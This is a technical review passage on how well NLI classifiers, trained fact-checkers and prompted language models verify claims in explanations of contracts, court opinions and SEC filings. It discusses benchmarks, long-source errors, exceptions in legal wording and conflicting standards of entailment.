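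### Fact-checkers, prompted models and decision models

Since then, evaluators have moved towards prompted language models and fact-checking models trained on claims and documents that a larger language model generated.

*MiniCheck* introduced an influential method for training fact-checking models. It used GPT-4 to generate realistic factual errors that were hard to spot, and trained small models to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. This is closer than the caption task to checking an explanation of a contract, where a deadline may be in one sentence and the definition of "day" in another. The best of these models, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. A later version with 7 billion parameters learned from 35,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

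In *FaithLens*, one of the more elaborate successors, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give a short explanation with each verdict. They had a reasoning model write an explanation for each public training example. They discarded examples where the reasoning model's verdict disagreed with the original label, and kept only explanations that made the model they were training more confident of the right label. They also removed examples that did not help with a varied set of other cases, which left 28,000 of the original 52,000. A second stage of training rewarded the model for a correct verdict, and separately for an explanation that led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict.

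FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 on a cleaned set of twelve benchmarks, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Macro-F1 averages a score for each label that balances missed cases against false alarms. Without the filters, FaithLens scored 81.2, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. However, the reward for explanations tests whether they lead another model to the right answer, not whether they describe how FaithLens reached its verdict, so a lawyer should read them as pointers to the evidence.

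Prompted language models need no special training data, and their instructions can include rules for a particular job, such as treating a missing exception as an error. Their disadvantages are the price and, with some models, the form of the output.

| Verifier | Training data | Input limit | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER or ANLI | Usually 512 tokens | Low; runs on an ordinary computer | Probabilities for three labels |
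| Trained fact-checker | Mostly synthetic claims, often fewer than 100,000 | Up to about 128,000 tokens for FaithLens's base model | About $0.10 for 1,200 claims with FaithLens | Usually one probability of support; FaithLens gives a label and an explanation |
| Prompted language model | General training, plus written instructions | Often hundreds of thousands of tokens | $15.30 for the same 1,200 claims with GPT-5.2 | A verdict in words, sometimes without a probability |

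Most fact-checkers classify claims only as supported or unsupported, so an evaluator who wants to count neutral and contradicted claims separately needs a three-label classifier or a model prompted to use all three labels.

A language model that writes its verdict can still produce an entailment score if its provider reveals the probabilities of the words it generates. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write "1" if the source entailed the text and "0" if not, and used the probability of "1" as the score, with a cut-off of 0.5. If the provider withholds these probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence in words, but that is a different quantity and not a substitute for the probability.

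In 2026 several companies released decision models, which combine features of both. The user writes a question and lists the permitted answers, as with a prompted model, and the decision model returns an answer with a probability and no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of these, TypeSafe's Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. At those rates, checking 10,000 explanations with ten claims each would cost about $5 with Jev and about $890 with Astra.

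Jev and Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 73.3% and 73.8%. But Jev's false entailment rate was 23.2%, against 14.1% for Astra, a difference too large to be due to chance. Jev's balanced accuracy stayed close to Astra's because it rejected fewer supported claims. Astra would be the better choice for checking legal explanations if the budget allowed it.

Do Rosario and Atef also tried using Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and Astra's otherwise. This kept balanced accuracy at 74.1% and cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims, but the false entailment rate was still 19.2%. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often, not from using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send.

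### Where LLM-AggreFact stands in late 2026

The 495 claims came from LLM-AggreFact, which has largely replaced TRUE as the standard benchmark. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each example has a document or set of documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim. The benchmark combines eleven datasets, and a verifier's score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on each. Systems may not be tuned separately for each dataset.

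In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) recorded the leading scores on 15 November 2026 and added a system that they sell. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and runs questions about them through two decision models. If the two do not both confidently find support, it also uses a general language model. It counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. The table also includes two older verifiers, with scores that Bespoke Labs' *bespoke minicheck* reported in 2024, when the first of the two led the leaderboard.

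| Verifier | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not listed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Not listed | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| HHEM 2.1 (2024) | Not listed | 71.8 |

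The best score has risen by only about two points since 2024, though errors in the benchmark's labels probably hold scores down. Size helps little at this level, since the 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 scores within two points of the 27-billion version. Large general models are not clearly ahead either. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general language model that GauntletScore uses scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference too small to show which is better. Scores from different samples are hard to compare. Jev, for example, scored 78.7% on the full test and 73.3% on the 495 claims.

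The order at the top means very little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, and catching one more unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN would raise a system's average across the eleven datasets by 0.08 points. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims but has the same weight as every other dataset.

The classifiers differ much more in the types of error they make than in their average accuracy. On the same sample, one of GauntletScore's decision models, used alone, kept 89.5% of supported claims and had a false entailment rate of 32.2%. The general language model kept 79.7% of supported claims and had a false entailment rate of 20.5%. Their balanced accuracies were within a point of each other. At those rates, if 90% of the claims in a set of explanations were supported, the decision model would mark about 84% as supported and the language model about 74%. A company could therefore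 raise its published faithfulness figure by about ten points by switching from the language model to the decision model.

AggreFact-CNN is also the part of the benchmark that comes closest to testing explanations that stay near their source's wording. Its summaries are several sentences long and mostly correct, with an occasional wrong detail. The same decision model caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries in the full test, while GauntletScore caught 33. The decision model's misses are consistent with the overlap shortcut, but overlap may not be the main cause. Of the 15 summaries that GauntletScore got right and the decision model got wrong, eight depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time, so the decision model may simply have missed a single error in a long text.

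None of the eleven datasets consists of legal or financial documents. Two contain news summaries, and two contain summaries of interviews and meetings. The others draw on Wikipedia, answers from search tools and chatbots, and steps in written reasoning. ExpertQA is the closest to professional text. Specialists in many fields, including law, wrote its questions, but the evidence is mostly web pages rather than contracts or statutes. It is also the hardest dataset for the leading systems, which score between 59.0% and 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%. The leaderboard is therefore little help in choosing a verifier for contracts, or for company filings, where verifiers lose accuracy.

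## What happens when the source passage is long

Contracts and company filings are far longer than the texts most NLI classifiers were trained on. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) report in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* that the average premise has 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MNLI. For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected confidentiality agreements to test NLI on whole contracts. These agreements average 2,254 tokens, and 86% of them exceed the 512 tokens that BERT accepts, even though confidentiality agreements are short for contracts. Thrift (2026) writes in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a blog post about checking financial answers, that an annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) routinely exceeds 100,000 tokens.

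### Four causes of error

The simplest problem is truncation. Most NLI-based methods use small encoders with the same input limit as BERT, as *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) points out, and the software often cuts off the rest of the source without a warning. For the average agreement in ContractNLI, that removes more than three-quarters of the text. The cut can make a score too low or too high. If the model sees only page one, a correct statement about a clause on page five fails because page one neither supports nor contradicts it. If page one requires the recipient to return all copies but page five makes an exception, the false statement that the recipient may keep nothing will probably pass.

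Even if the whole source fits, the evidence may be in several places. Most of the entailed or contradicted hypotheses in ContractNLI had one or two evidence passages, but some had up to nine, partly because the annotators also marked passages that repeated a point. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a father and son catch nothing on a fishing trip, accept fish from a stranger they helped, and agree to pretend they caught them. The mother then asks how they managed to freeze the fish before getting home. A reader has to combine the gift, the pretence and her question to conclude that the two made fools of themselves.

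A long source can also contain irrelevant text that resembles the claim, which can lead the verifier to the wrong result. A contract might give the recipient 30 days to return copies, 30 days to pay an invoice and 60 days to give notice. If an explanation wrongly says the notice period is 30 days, two clauses match its number and the third matches its subject, so the verifier may accept it.

Finally, a classifier trained only on short premises has not been trained to find the relevant sentence among fifty, or to combine two that are far apart. Mishra and colleagues thought this was the main reason NLI models did badly at checking summaries. The articles in two summary-checking test sets averaged 546 and 738 words. They turned multiple-choice reading tests into NLI pairs with longer premises, averaging 271 words in one case. Models trained on these pairs checked summaries better than a model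 trained on MNLI.

A larger input limit fixes only truncation, and NLI models can also make errors on texts that fit within the limit. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) includes an example with a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. An NLI model that received both texts whole gave the summary an entailment probability of 0.91.

### Scoring sentence pairs

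SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. In the same example, this produces twelve entailment scores. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps only the highest score across the source sentences. These maximums are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence now stands out. Their mean, 0.67, is the summary's score.

Splitting both texts into sentences returns the NLI model to the kind of input it was trained on and avoids truncation. On six sets of news summaries, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 61.3% for an NLI model that took the whole article as its premise. The benefit depended on the model's training. Splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% for a model trained on MNLI alone, but a model trained on MNLI and VitaminC scored 72.1% whether or not the texts were split. Glover and colleagues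 found a small advantage for keeping the article whole, provided that the summary was split into sentences.

Checking an explanation against one sentence at a time misses evidence that spans several sentences. For example, one sentence may impose a duty to return copies, while another defines copies to include emails. A correct explanation that relies on both sentences gets a low score.

Exceptions cause the opposite error. Suppose a verifier compares the statement "The recipient may keep nothing" with each clause separately. Clause 4 requires the recipient to return all copies, so the verifier gives the statement an entailment score of 0.90. Clause 9 contains the exception, and for that clause the verifier gives scores of 0.01 for entailment and 0.95 for contradiction. The maximum entailment score is still 0.90, so the statement passes despite the contradiction. An evaluator can reduce this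 risk by also keeping the highest contradiction score and asking a person to check any statement for which both are high.

Laban and colleagues also worried that a maximum depends too much on one extreme score. Their alternative counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score bands, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a single score. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%, but a reviewer can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence. The counts also grow with the length of the source, so a layer trained on news articles may not work well on a contract.

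### The cost of taking a maximum

Taking the maximum gives an unsupported claim one chance to pass for every chunk of the source, where a chunk can be a sentence or a longer stretch of text. Let f be the probability that the verifier wrongly finds entailment in any one chunk. The claim fails only if the verifier rejects all m chunks, and if its errors are independent, this has probability (1 − f)^m. Therefore:

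chance of at least one false entailment = 1 − (1 − f)^m

The average agreement in ContractNLI has about 78 passages, each a sentence or a list item. If f is 1%, the verifier correctly rejects an unsupported claim in 99% of comparisons with a single passage, but the probability that it rejects the claim in all 78 comparisons is 0.99^78, or about 0.46. It would therefore pass about 54% of unsupported claims. To keep that figure down to 5%, f would have to be about 0.07%, or one error in 1,500 comparisons.

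The chance of an error also rises with the length of the source. With f still at 1%, it is about 5% for five chunks and 86% for 196, roughly the number of 512-token chunks in a 100,000-token filing. Explanations of long filings could therefore get higher faithfulness scores than explanations of short contracts, even if both sets contained the same share of unsupported claims. An evaluator who uses a maximum should report results separately for short and long sources, and may need a stricter cut-off for the long ones.

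Real errors are not independent. If the verifier misjudges a clause once, it will probably do so again where the contract repeats that clause in similar terms. This correlation makes the true chance of at least one error lower than 54%. If the verifier always made the same decision on all 78 passages, the chance would be 1%.

Even when fewer unsupported claims pass overall, the check can miss almost all of the misleading ones. Suppose that one unsupported claim in ten is misleading and has a 10% chance of passing at each passage, while the other nine have no chance. The average f is still 1%. Over a long source, the misleading claims almost always pass and the others never do, so about 10% of the unsupported claims pass. The misleading claims are likely to be those that closely resemble a real clause, such as a statement of a duty without its exception, and readers are least likely to notice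 these errors.

### Using larger chunks

An evaluator can reduce the number of chances by making the chunks larger. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* with a method called SCALE, which splits the source into chunks of about 512 tokens but still splits the generated text into sentences. For each chunk and sentence, SCALE prompts Flan-T5 to judge whether the chunk implies the sentence. It turns the logits for "Yes" and "No" into a probability and keeps each sentence's highest probability across the chunks.

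Checking ten claims against the average ContractNLI agreement would take 780 comparisons if each passage were compared separately, but only 50 if the agreement were split into five chunks. A larger chunk is also more likely to contain both a definition and the clause that uses it. However, f may be higher for a large chunk because it contains more text that resembles the claim, so reducing m from 78 to 5 may help less than the formula suggests.

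Lattimer and colleagues built ScreenEval to test SCALE. It contains summaries of 52 television scripts, which average 6,073 tokens. On the ranking measure that TRUE uses, SCALE scored 76.1% with a large version of Flan-T5. The best other metric in that comparison, which was question-based, scored 73.5% and took six times as long. The trained version of SummaC scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

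SummaC and SCALE use different language models, so their scores alone do not show how much the larger chunks helped. In a test with only SCALE, which is better evidence, accuracy rose sharply as the chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens. SCALE's stronger language model probably explains why it also beat earlier metrics on the TRUE benchmark, where most texts have fewer than 512 tokens and fit in a single chunk.

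Larger chunks make it harder to find the evidence. SCALE looks for it by splitting the source in half, keeping the half with the higher score, and repeating this until one line remains. With a larger version of Flan-T5, it found the right line 47% of the time, compared with 34% and 41% for the two rival methods. At that rate, a lawyer using it to find evidence would still be sent to the wrong line more than half the time.

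A chunk boundary can still separate a duty from its exception, or split a sentence. Koreeda and Manning let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that every passage appears whole in at least one chunk with some text around it. Overlap doesn't bring a duty and its exception into the same chunk if they are ten pages apart. Their model also estimates how likely each passage is to be evidence. When it combines the results, it gives more weight to chunks that are more likely to contain evidence, instead of taking the maximum. This reduces the influence of irrelevant chunks, but the model has to be trained on contracts in which people have marked the evidence.

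### Retrieving the relevant paragraphs first

A retrieval step searches the source for the paragraphs most relevant to a claim and gives the verifier only those. The verifier processes them together, so it can combine evidence from different paragraphs, which it cannot do when it scores each chunk separately.

*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) uses US court opinions to test the effect of premise length. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its main point in parentheses. Bruno and Roth used these summaries as hypotheses. For each one, the long premise was the majority opinion in the cited case, and the short premise was only the pages the judge cited. A difference in results between the two versions therefore can't come from a change of subject or legal vocabulary.

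The summaries provided the entailed examples. A program created contradictions by adding or removing a negation, and neutral examples by pairing a summary with a similar opinion from an unrelated case. The full dataset has about 140,000 examples. The experiments used opinions of up to 4,096 tokens. The median opinion had 2,339 tokens, and the median short premise had 711.

Bruno and Roth used BM25 to retrieve the five paragraphs that best matched the hypothesis. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The table shows the accuracy of three models on the long premises, where guessing would give about 33%.

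| Training premises | Text at the test | ALBERT | BART | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Opinion, up to the model's limit | 74.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Short | Five best paragraphs | 81.6% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Long | Opinion, up to the model's limit | 78.1% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| Five best paragraphs of long | Five best paragraphs | 85.2% | 87.5% | 82.7% |

Retrieval helped every model in the table, including those trained only on short premises. BART, for example, gained 14.6 points without any training on long opinions. With retrieval, the models did about as well on the long premises as on the short ones.

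But retrieval did not make up for the lack of long training examples. The best model trained without them was a version of ALBERT that used retrieval on short premises in training and on long ones in testing. It reached 82.5%, five points below the best model trained on paragraphs from long premises. The cited pages and the full opinion come from the same case, so a change of domain can't explain the gap. Bruno and Roth concluded that at least some fields, including law, need large training sets with long premises.

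BigBird can process 4,096 tokens, so it could read the opinions in this test without truncation. Cutting them to five paragraphs still raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 82.7%, probably because this removed irrelevant paragraphs. BigBird also did worse than ALBERT, which can process only 512 tokens, but the BigBird model was a smaller version, which may account for some of the difference.

The labels are imperfect, matching those of paid workers on 88.8% of the long examples that Bruno and Roth checked. A model that saw only the hypothesis reached about 55% accuracy, so part of the models' accuracy comes from the wording of the hypotheses. In the checked sample, label errors tended to shrink the five-point gap. All the models date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact gap is weak evidence about current verifiers.

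Retrieval can miss exceptions in a contract because it searches with the words of the claim, so it tends to find text that agrees with the claim. If an explanation leaves out an exception, the query also lacks the exception's words. A search for "The recipient must return all copies" will retrieve clause 4, but it may miss a clause that says "Nothing in this agreement overrides a statutory duty to retain records", which shares none of the claim's main words. Even a good verifier cannot detect the error if it is not given that clause.

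An evaluator can reduce these errors by always including the definitions and following cross-references. Using embeddings to search by meaning would also help find exceptions that are worded differently from the claim. But none of these methods works for claims that something is absent. To check that a contract has no arbitration clause, the verifier needs the whole contract, since no five paragraphs can establish that.

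### Putting the whole document in the prompt

A prompted language model with a large enough input limit can process the whole source and combine distant clauses. On ScreenEval, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 78.0, while SCALE, using a larger version of Flan-T5, reached 73.9 even after Lattimer and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave it the best score. ChatGPT, then limited to 4,096 tokens, scored 56.5 on shortened scripts. Checking 52 scripts with GPT-4 cost $102.

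The main test on financial documents is *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions and answers about SEC filings. The filings include annual reports, reports of major events, mutual fund summaries and statements to shareholders before a vote. The verifier receives a question, an answer and an extract, and decides whether the extract supports the answer.

According to Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Beyond Binary Detection*, Ji and colleagues built the dataset from chunks of about 500 tokens taken from the filings. They had Llama 3.3 70B write questions with correct and incorrect answers, and human experts checked some of these. They then added real filing text around each chunk to make extracts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. The question, answer and evidence stay the same as the extract grows, so a fall in accuracy must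 come from the added text or the position of the evidence.

On the original short chunks, Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1 score, 0.916, but this is probably too high because it had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 when it reasoned before answering and 0.848 when it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better than guessing.

Thrift reports that accuracy then fell significantly for all the models as the extracts grew to 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, but does not give the size of the drops. Ji and colleagues report "severe challenges" for models without special training, and found that open models did better after training on PHANTOM.

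PHANTOM may understate the effect of source length. Its incorrect answers average 76.5 words and its correct ones 35.0, so a verifier could do fairly well by rejecting long answers, and that shortcut works equally well with 2,000 or 30,000 tokens of source text. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, an audit of detectors that use a language model's internal activity, found a similar problem in a test whose incorrect answers were written to be hard to spot. A detector did almost as well on that test from the answer alone as with the question and source included. However, the later study by Chen, Zhu and Wang found no link between the length of the extract and the share of errors that a prompted verifier missed.

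### How much the models of 2026 have changed

Truncation is no longer a serious problem for anyone who can afford a large model, since many large models accept a full annual report. The evidence on the other causes comes mostly from tasks in which a model has to find or use information, and these are related to checking a claim but not the same as it.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested 31 models in January on artificial documents, so none of the answers could have been in their training data. The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of text, but did significantly worse with 128,000 or 200,000, even though these lengths were well within their input limits. Questions that required combining several documents were much harder than questions about one.

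Results on financial filings are similar. *DEEPCHART* (August 2026) tested eight models on extracting figures from company filings and charting them. Adding a moderate amount of text around the relevant tables made little difference, but performance clearly dropped when the models received full annual reports. The study suggests that irrelevant tables and notes made the right figures harder to find. An evaluator can therefore probably give the verifier a few pages on either side of the relevant table with little risk.

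The newest models are very good at recognising that a document does not contain something. In *HALC-Bench*, a test updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models about measurements that the target document did not include, to see whether they would invent evidence. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided this on all 204 questions, and GPT-5.5 did so on 98.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only 81.4%, so a large input limit does not guarantee a reliable answer. Newer versions of these models have since come out. A verifier has to reject invented details too, but it also has to notice an exception that changes the meaning of a real clause, which HALC-Bench does not test.

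Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing benchmarks for verifiers and found that ones with long source documents are "severely lacking", partly because long examples are hard for people to label. An evaluator can run a smaller test without labelling whole filings from scratch. A lawyer or analyst marks all the passages that bear on each claim, including definitions and exceptions, and labels the claim. The evaluator then runs the verifier on the claim twice, once with those passages and once with the full document. If the verifier is right with the passages and wrong with the full document, the problem is the length of the source. If it is wrong both times, a better search or a larger input limit will not help.

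## How entailment scores behave on legal text

A verifier can misjudge a legal claim even when given the right passage, because a few words in a contract or court opinion can reverse the meaning of the rest. Lawyers and logicians also disagree about what counts as entailment, so a verifier can be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

### Why legal wording is difficult

The invented examples in this table show five common sources of error.

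| Source of error | Source text | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The recipient may not disclose the report, except to its employees. | The recipient may not disclose the report to its employees. | Contradiction |
| Defined term | The recipient may share the report with its Representatives. | The recipient may share the report with its accountants. | Neutral, unless the premise includes a definition that covers accountants |
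| Cross-reference | Subject to clause 12, the tenant may sublet the flat. | The tenant may sublet the flat. | Neutral until the premise includes clause 12 |
| Condition | The statement is admissible if the witness has died. | The statement is admissible. | Neutral |
| Speaker | A dissenting judge writes: "The search was unlawful." | The court held that the search was unlawful. | Contradiction, if the majority upheld the search |

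Every claim repeats most of its source's words, which raises its entailment score because NLI models tend to treat word overlap as evidence of entailment. Modal verbs cause a similar problem. "The company must disclose the report" entails "The company may disclose the report", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

Koreeda and Manning measured how exceptions affected the model they built for ContractNLI. An exception in the same passage affected 12% of the pairs of contract and hypothesis, and an exception elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away, affected 7%. For each hypothesis, either entailment or contradiction is the more common label, and the model did well on that label with or without an exception. On the rarer label, its accuracy was 77% without an exception in the passage and 40% with one. For exceptions elsewhere in the contract, accuracy fell from 72% to zero.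 The rarer label made up only 6% or 7% of the pairs with exceptions, so the accuracies with exceptions come from few examples. They suggest that the model often predicted the more common label for the hypothesis even when an exception was present.

Koreeda and Manning expected defined terms to cause errors too, because a reader has to combine the clause with the definition. They found no such effect. Accuracy on the common label was 93% when the clause used a defined term and 91% when it did not. But this is weak evidence that defined terms don't cause errors, because none of the pairs with a defined term had the rarer label, so the model could get them right without using the definition.

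### ContractNLI and its weak contradiction scores

Koreeda and Manning wrote 17 hypotheses about confidentiality agreements and tested each one on all 607 agreements in the dataset. One hypothesis is that the recipient may share some of the information with some of its employees. Another is that the recipient must destroy or return some of the information when the agreement ends. Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses, but a researcher in computational linguistics decided the labels with help from two crowdworkers, so the answers counted as correct are not lawyers' judgments.

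ContractNLI's test set has 2,091 pairs from 123 agreements, of which 968 are entailments, 220 are contradictions and 903 are "not mentioned", its name for neutral. Always choosing the most common label for each hypothesis would get 67.4% right, which is a fairer baseline than the 33% expected from guessing.

The table gives the results for several models after training on ContractNLI. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

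| Model | Earlier legal training | Accuracy | Contradiction F1 | Entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | None | 83.8% | 0.287 | 0.765 |
| BERT, base | Court opinions only | 83.1% | 0.289 | 0.783 |
| BERT, base | Court opinions and contracts | 79.4% | 0.272 | 0.746 |
| BERT, base | Confidentiality agreements | 86.4% | 0.326 | 0.820 |
| BERT, large | None | 87.5% | 0.357 | 0.834 |
| BERT, large | Confidentiality agreements | 87.5% | 0.389 | 0.839 |
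| DeBERTa, extra large | None | 88.5% | 0.360 | 0.855 |
| DeBERTa, extra large | Finding clauses in contracts | 89.2% | 0.405 | 0.859 |

Contradiction scores were less than half the entailment scores for every model in the table. Contradictions are rare, so the models had few examples to learn from. Koreeda and Manning also averaged F1 scores across hypotheses, which gives a hypothesis that only a few agreements contradict as much weight as any other. Missing one or two of those contradictions noticeably lowers the average.

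Part of the difficulty was finding the evidence. In a separate test, Koreeda and Manning removed the "not mentioned" cases and gave a large BERT model only the passages that people had marked as evidence. Its contradiction F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.62, but it still made errors even with the right passages.

Training on legal text had mixed effects. Training on court opinions made almost no difference, and a model trained on a mixture of opinions and contracts did worse than ordinary BERT. Training on confidentiality agreements raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.6 points but did not improve the larger model's. A "legal" label is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's quality. Similarity between the training text and the documents being checked seems to matter more, though it helped only modestly.

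The accuracy figures also overstate how well these models would check a new explanation. Koreeda and Manning replaced the text of each hypothesis with a meaningless symbol that identified the hypothesis but did not reveal its content. The large BERT model's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. It had learned from hundreds of agreements how to label each of 17 fixed hypotheses, and it made very little use of their wording. Claims in explanations are new each time, so a verifier cannot learn to label them this way.

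### Models that have not trained on the task

Verifiers for explanations are usually off-the-shelf models, and general NLI classifiers do much worse on legal text than on everyday text. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, cites a DeBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI that scored 66.3% in the 2023 round of COLIEE, a legal text processing competition. Models with that training usually exceed 90% on general tests. In the COLIEE task, a model must decide whether a bar exam statement follows from given articles of the Japanese Civil Code, so guessing would score about 50%. Large language models have since done better. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports 84.1% on validation questions for both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

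A classifier can also perform barely better than chance. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested one on French court decisions by pairing each passage with the hypothesis that it applies a particular article of law. The classifier got 55% right, and its verdicts correlated at 0.07 with the correct labels, where 0 is chance. Training on labelled decisions raised the correlation to 0.35, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.41. This task is harder than checking a paraphrase because courts often apply a rule without restating it.

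Prompted language models now score well on ContractNLI, though still below the specially trained BERT model from 2021. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) retrained that model, which scored 86.9%, and tested ten open models that can run on a user's own computer, which matters for confidential files. The best of the ten, Gemma-4 26B, scored 81.2% with no training on the task, but its contradiction F1 was higher than BERT's (0.443 versus 0.357). In an earlier comparison of nine mostly smaller models, *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), the top score was 77.5%.

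Baratov and colleagues found that, for most of the open models they tested, the probability of the chosen label was a poor guide to whether the label was right. Only two small Gemma models reliably gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones for all three labels, and Gemma-4 26B did so for none. This may be because the models wrote an explanation before the label, which could have made the label nearly certain whether or not it was right. An evaluator who uses such a probability as an entailment score can't expect a stricter cut-off to remove the errors.

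In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, including several commercial ones, on the full ContractNLI test set. Accuracy ranged from 74.2% to 83.2%. For five of the systems, the table gives the share of each label's cases that the system got right.

| System | Accuracy | Entailment | Contradiction | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 91.7% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
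| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 93.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 79.2% | 84.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| Jev | 77.4% | 86.9% | 77.3% | 67.2% |

The top three systems had almost the same accuracy but made different errors. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 45% of the contradictions and GPT-6 Astra missed about 25%, but Astra was worse at recognising when an agreement did not mention something. Jev, the decision model, found the most contradictions of all ten systems despite having the second-lowest accuracy. A law firm that mainly wants to catch statements that conflict with a contract could therefore choose the wrong system if it compared only accuracy.

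How an evaluator asks the question also changes individual answers. Zhang and colleagues tested every system twelve times on one hypothesis for each of 30 contracts, sometimes presenting the hypothesis alone and sometimes alongside the other 16. Adding the other hypotheses changed 15 of Qwen-3.5-9B's 90 answers, but eight changes were corrections and seven were new errors, so its accuracy barely changed. Even Claude Sonnet 5, which did best on this measure, got all twelve answers right for only 24 of the 30 hypotheses. Checking all the claims in an explanation with one request may therefore give different verdicts from checking them separately.

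Taking a majority vote among repeated answers helped very little, because many errors recurred every time. On 93 further contracts, Zhang and colleagues looked at hypotheses that a system got wrong in all twelve attempts. The three language models in this test made 15 such errors where the contract did not mention the subject, and in 13 of them the model answered "entailment".

Irrelevant legal language can cause errors too. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took a confidentiality agreement that did not say whether the recipient had to return the information. They added some addresses and the ceremonial opening found in many contracts ("WITNESSETH: WHEREAS..."), but did not change the operative clauses. The largest Qwen 3.5 model answered correctly in all ten attempts with the original text and in three out of ten with the new version. Across 200 ContractNLI examples, edits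 meant to preserve the answer lowered accuracy by 15.6% on average. Ordinary boilerplate should do less harm, because in this stress test a program tried dozens of edits to each example and kept the most damaging. The models also had their reasoning mode switched off.

### Two standards of entailment

Some errors on ContractNLI are open to dispute. One agreement in the study by Zhang and colleagues allows the recipient to use the information only as the agreement sets out. The hypothesis is that the agreement grants no right to the information, and the official label is "not mentioned". Jev answered "contradiction" all twelve times. That counts as a persistent error, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that permission to use information is a right to it.

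In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested how far ContractNLI's labels depend on this kind of interpretation. They relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, counting an inference as neutral if it needs an unstated assumption.

The new standard changed 109 of the 400 labels, or 27%. Of these, 71 moved from entailment to neutral, 18 from contradiction to neutral, 14 from neutral to entailment, 4 from neutral to contradiction, and one in each direction between entailment and contradiction. For example, one clause let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The clause was originally labeled as entailing that the recipient could use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues changed the label to neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

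Wang and colleagues list 153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral examples. These total 500, but the team relabelled 400 examples and had 610 after adding modified versions of some. They report that the most common label made up 48% of the data, and 295 is 48% of 610, so the neutral total probably describes the larger set. In that case, the other two totals should add up to 315 instead of 205. The mistake does not affect the count of changed labels, but it makes any figure that depends on the totals uncertain.

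Even under strict logic, two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral. Their kappa was 0.627, which means they achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over chance. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 49% of labels by chance. A logician settled the disputed cases.

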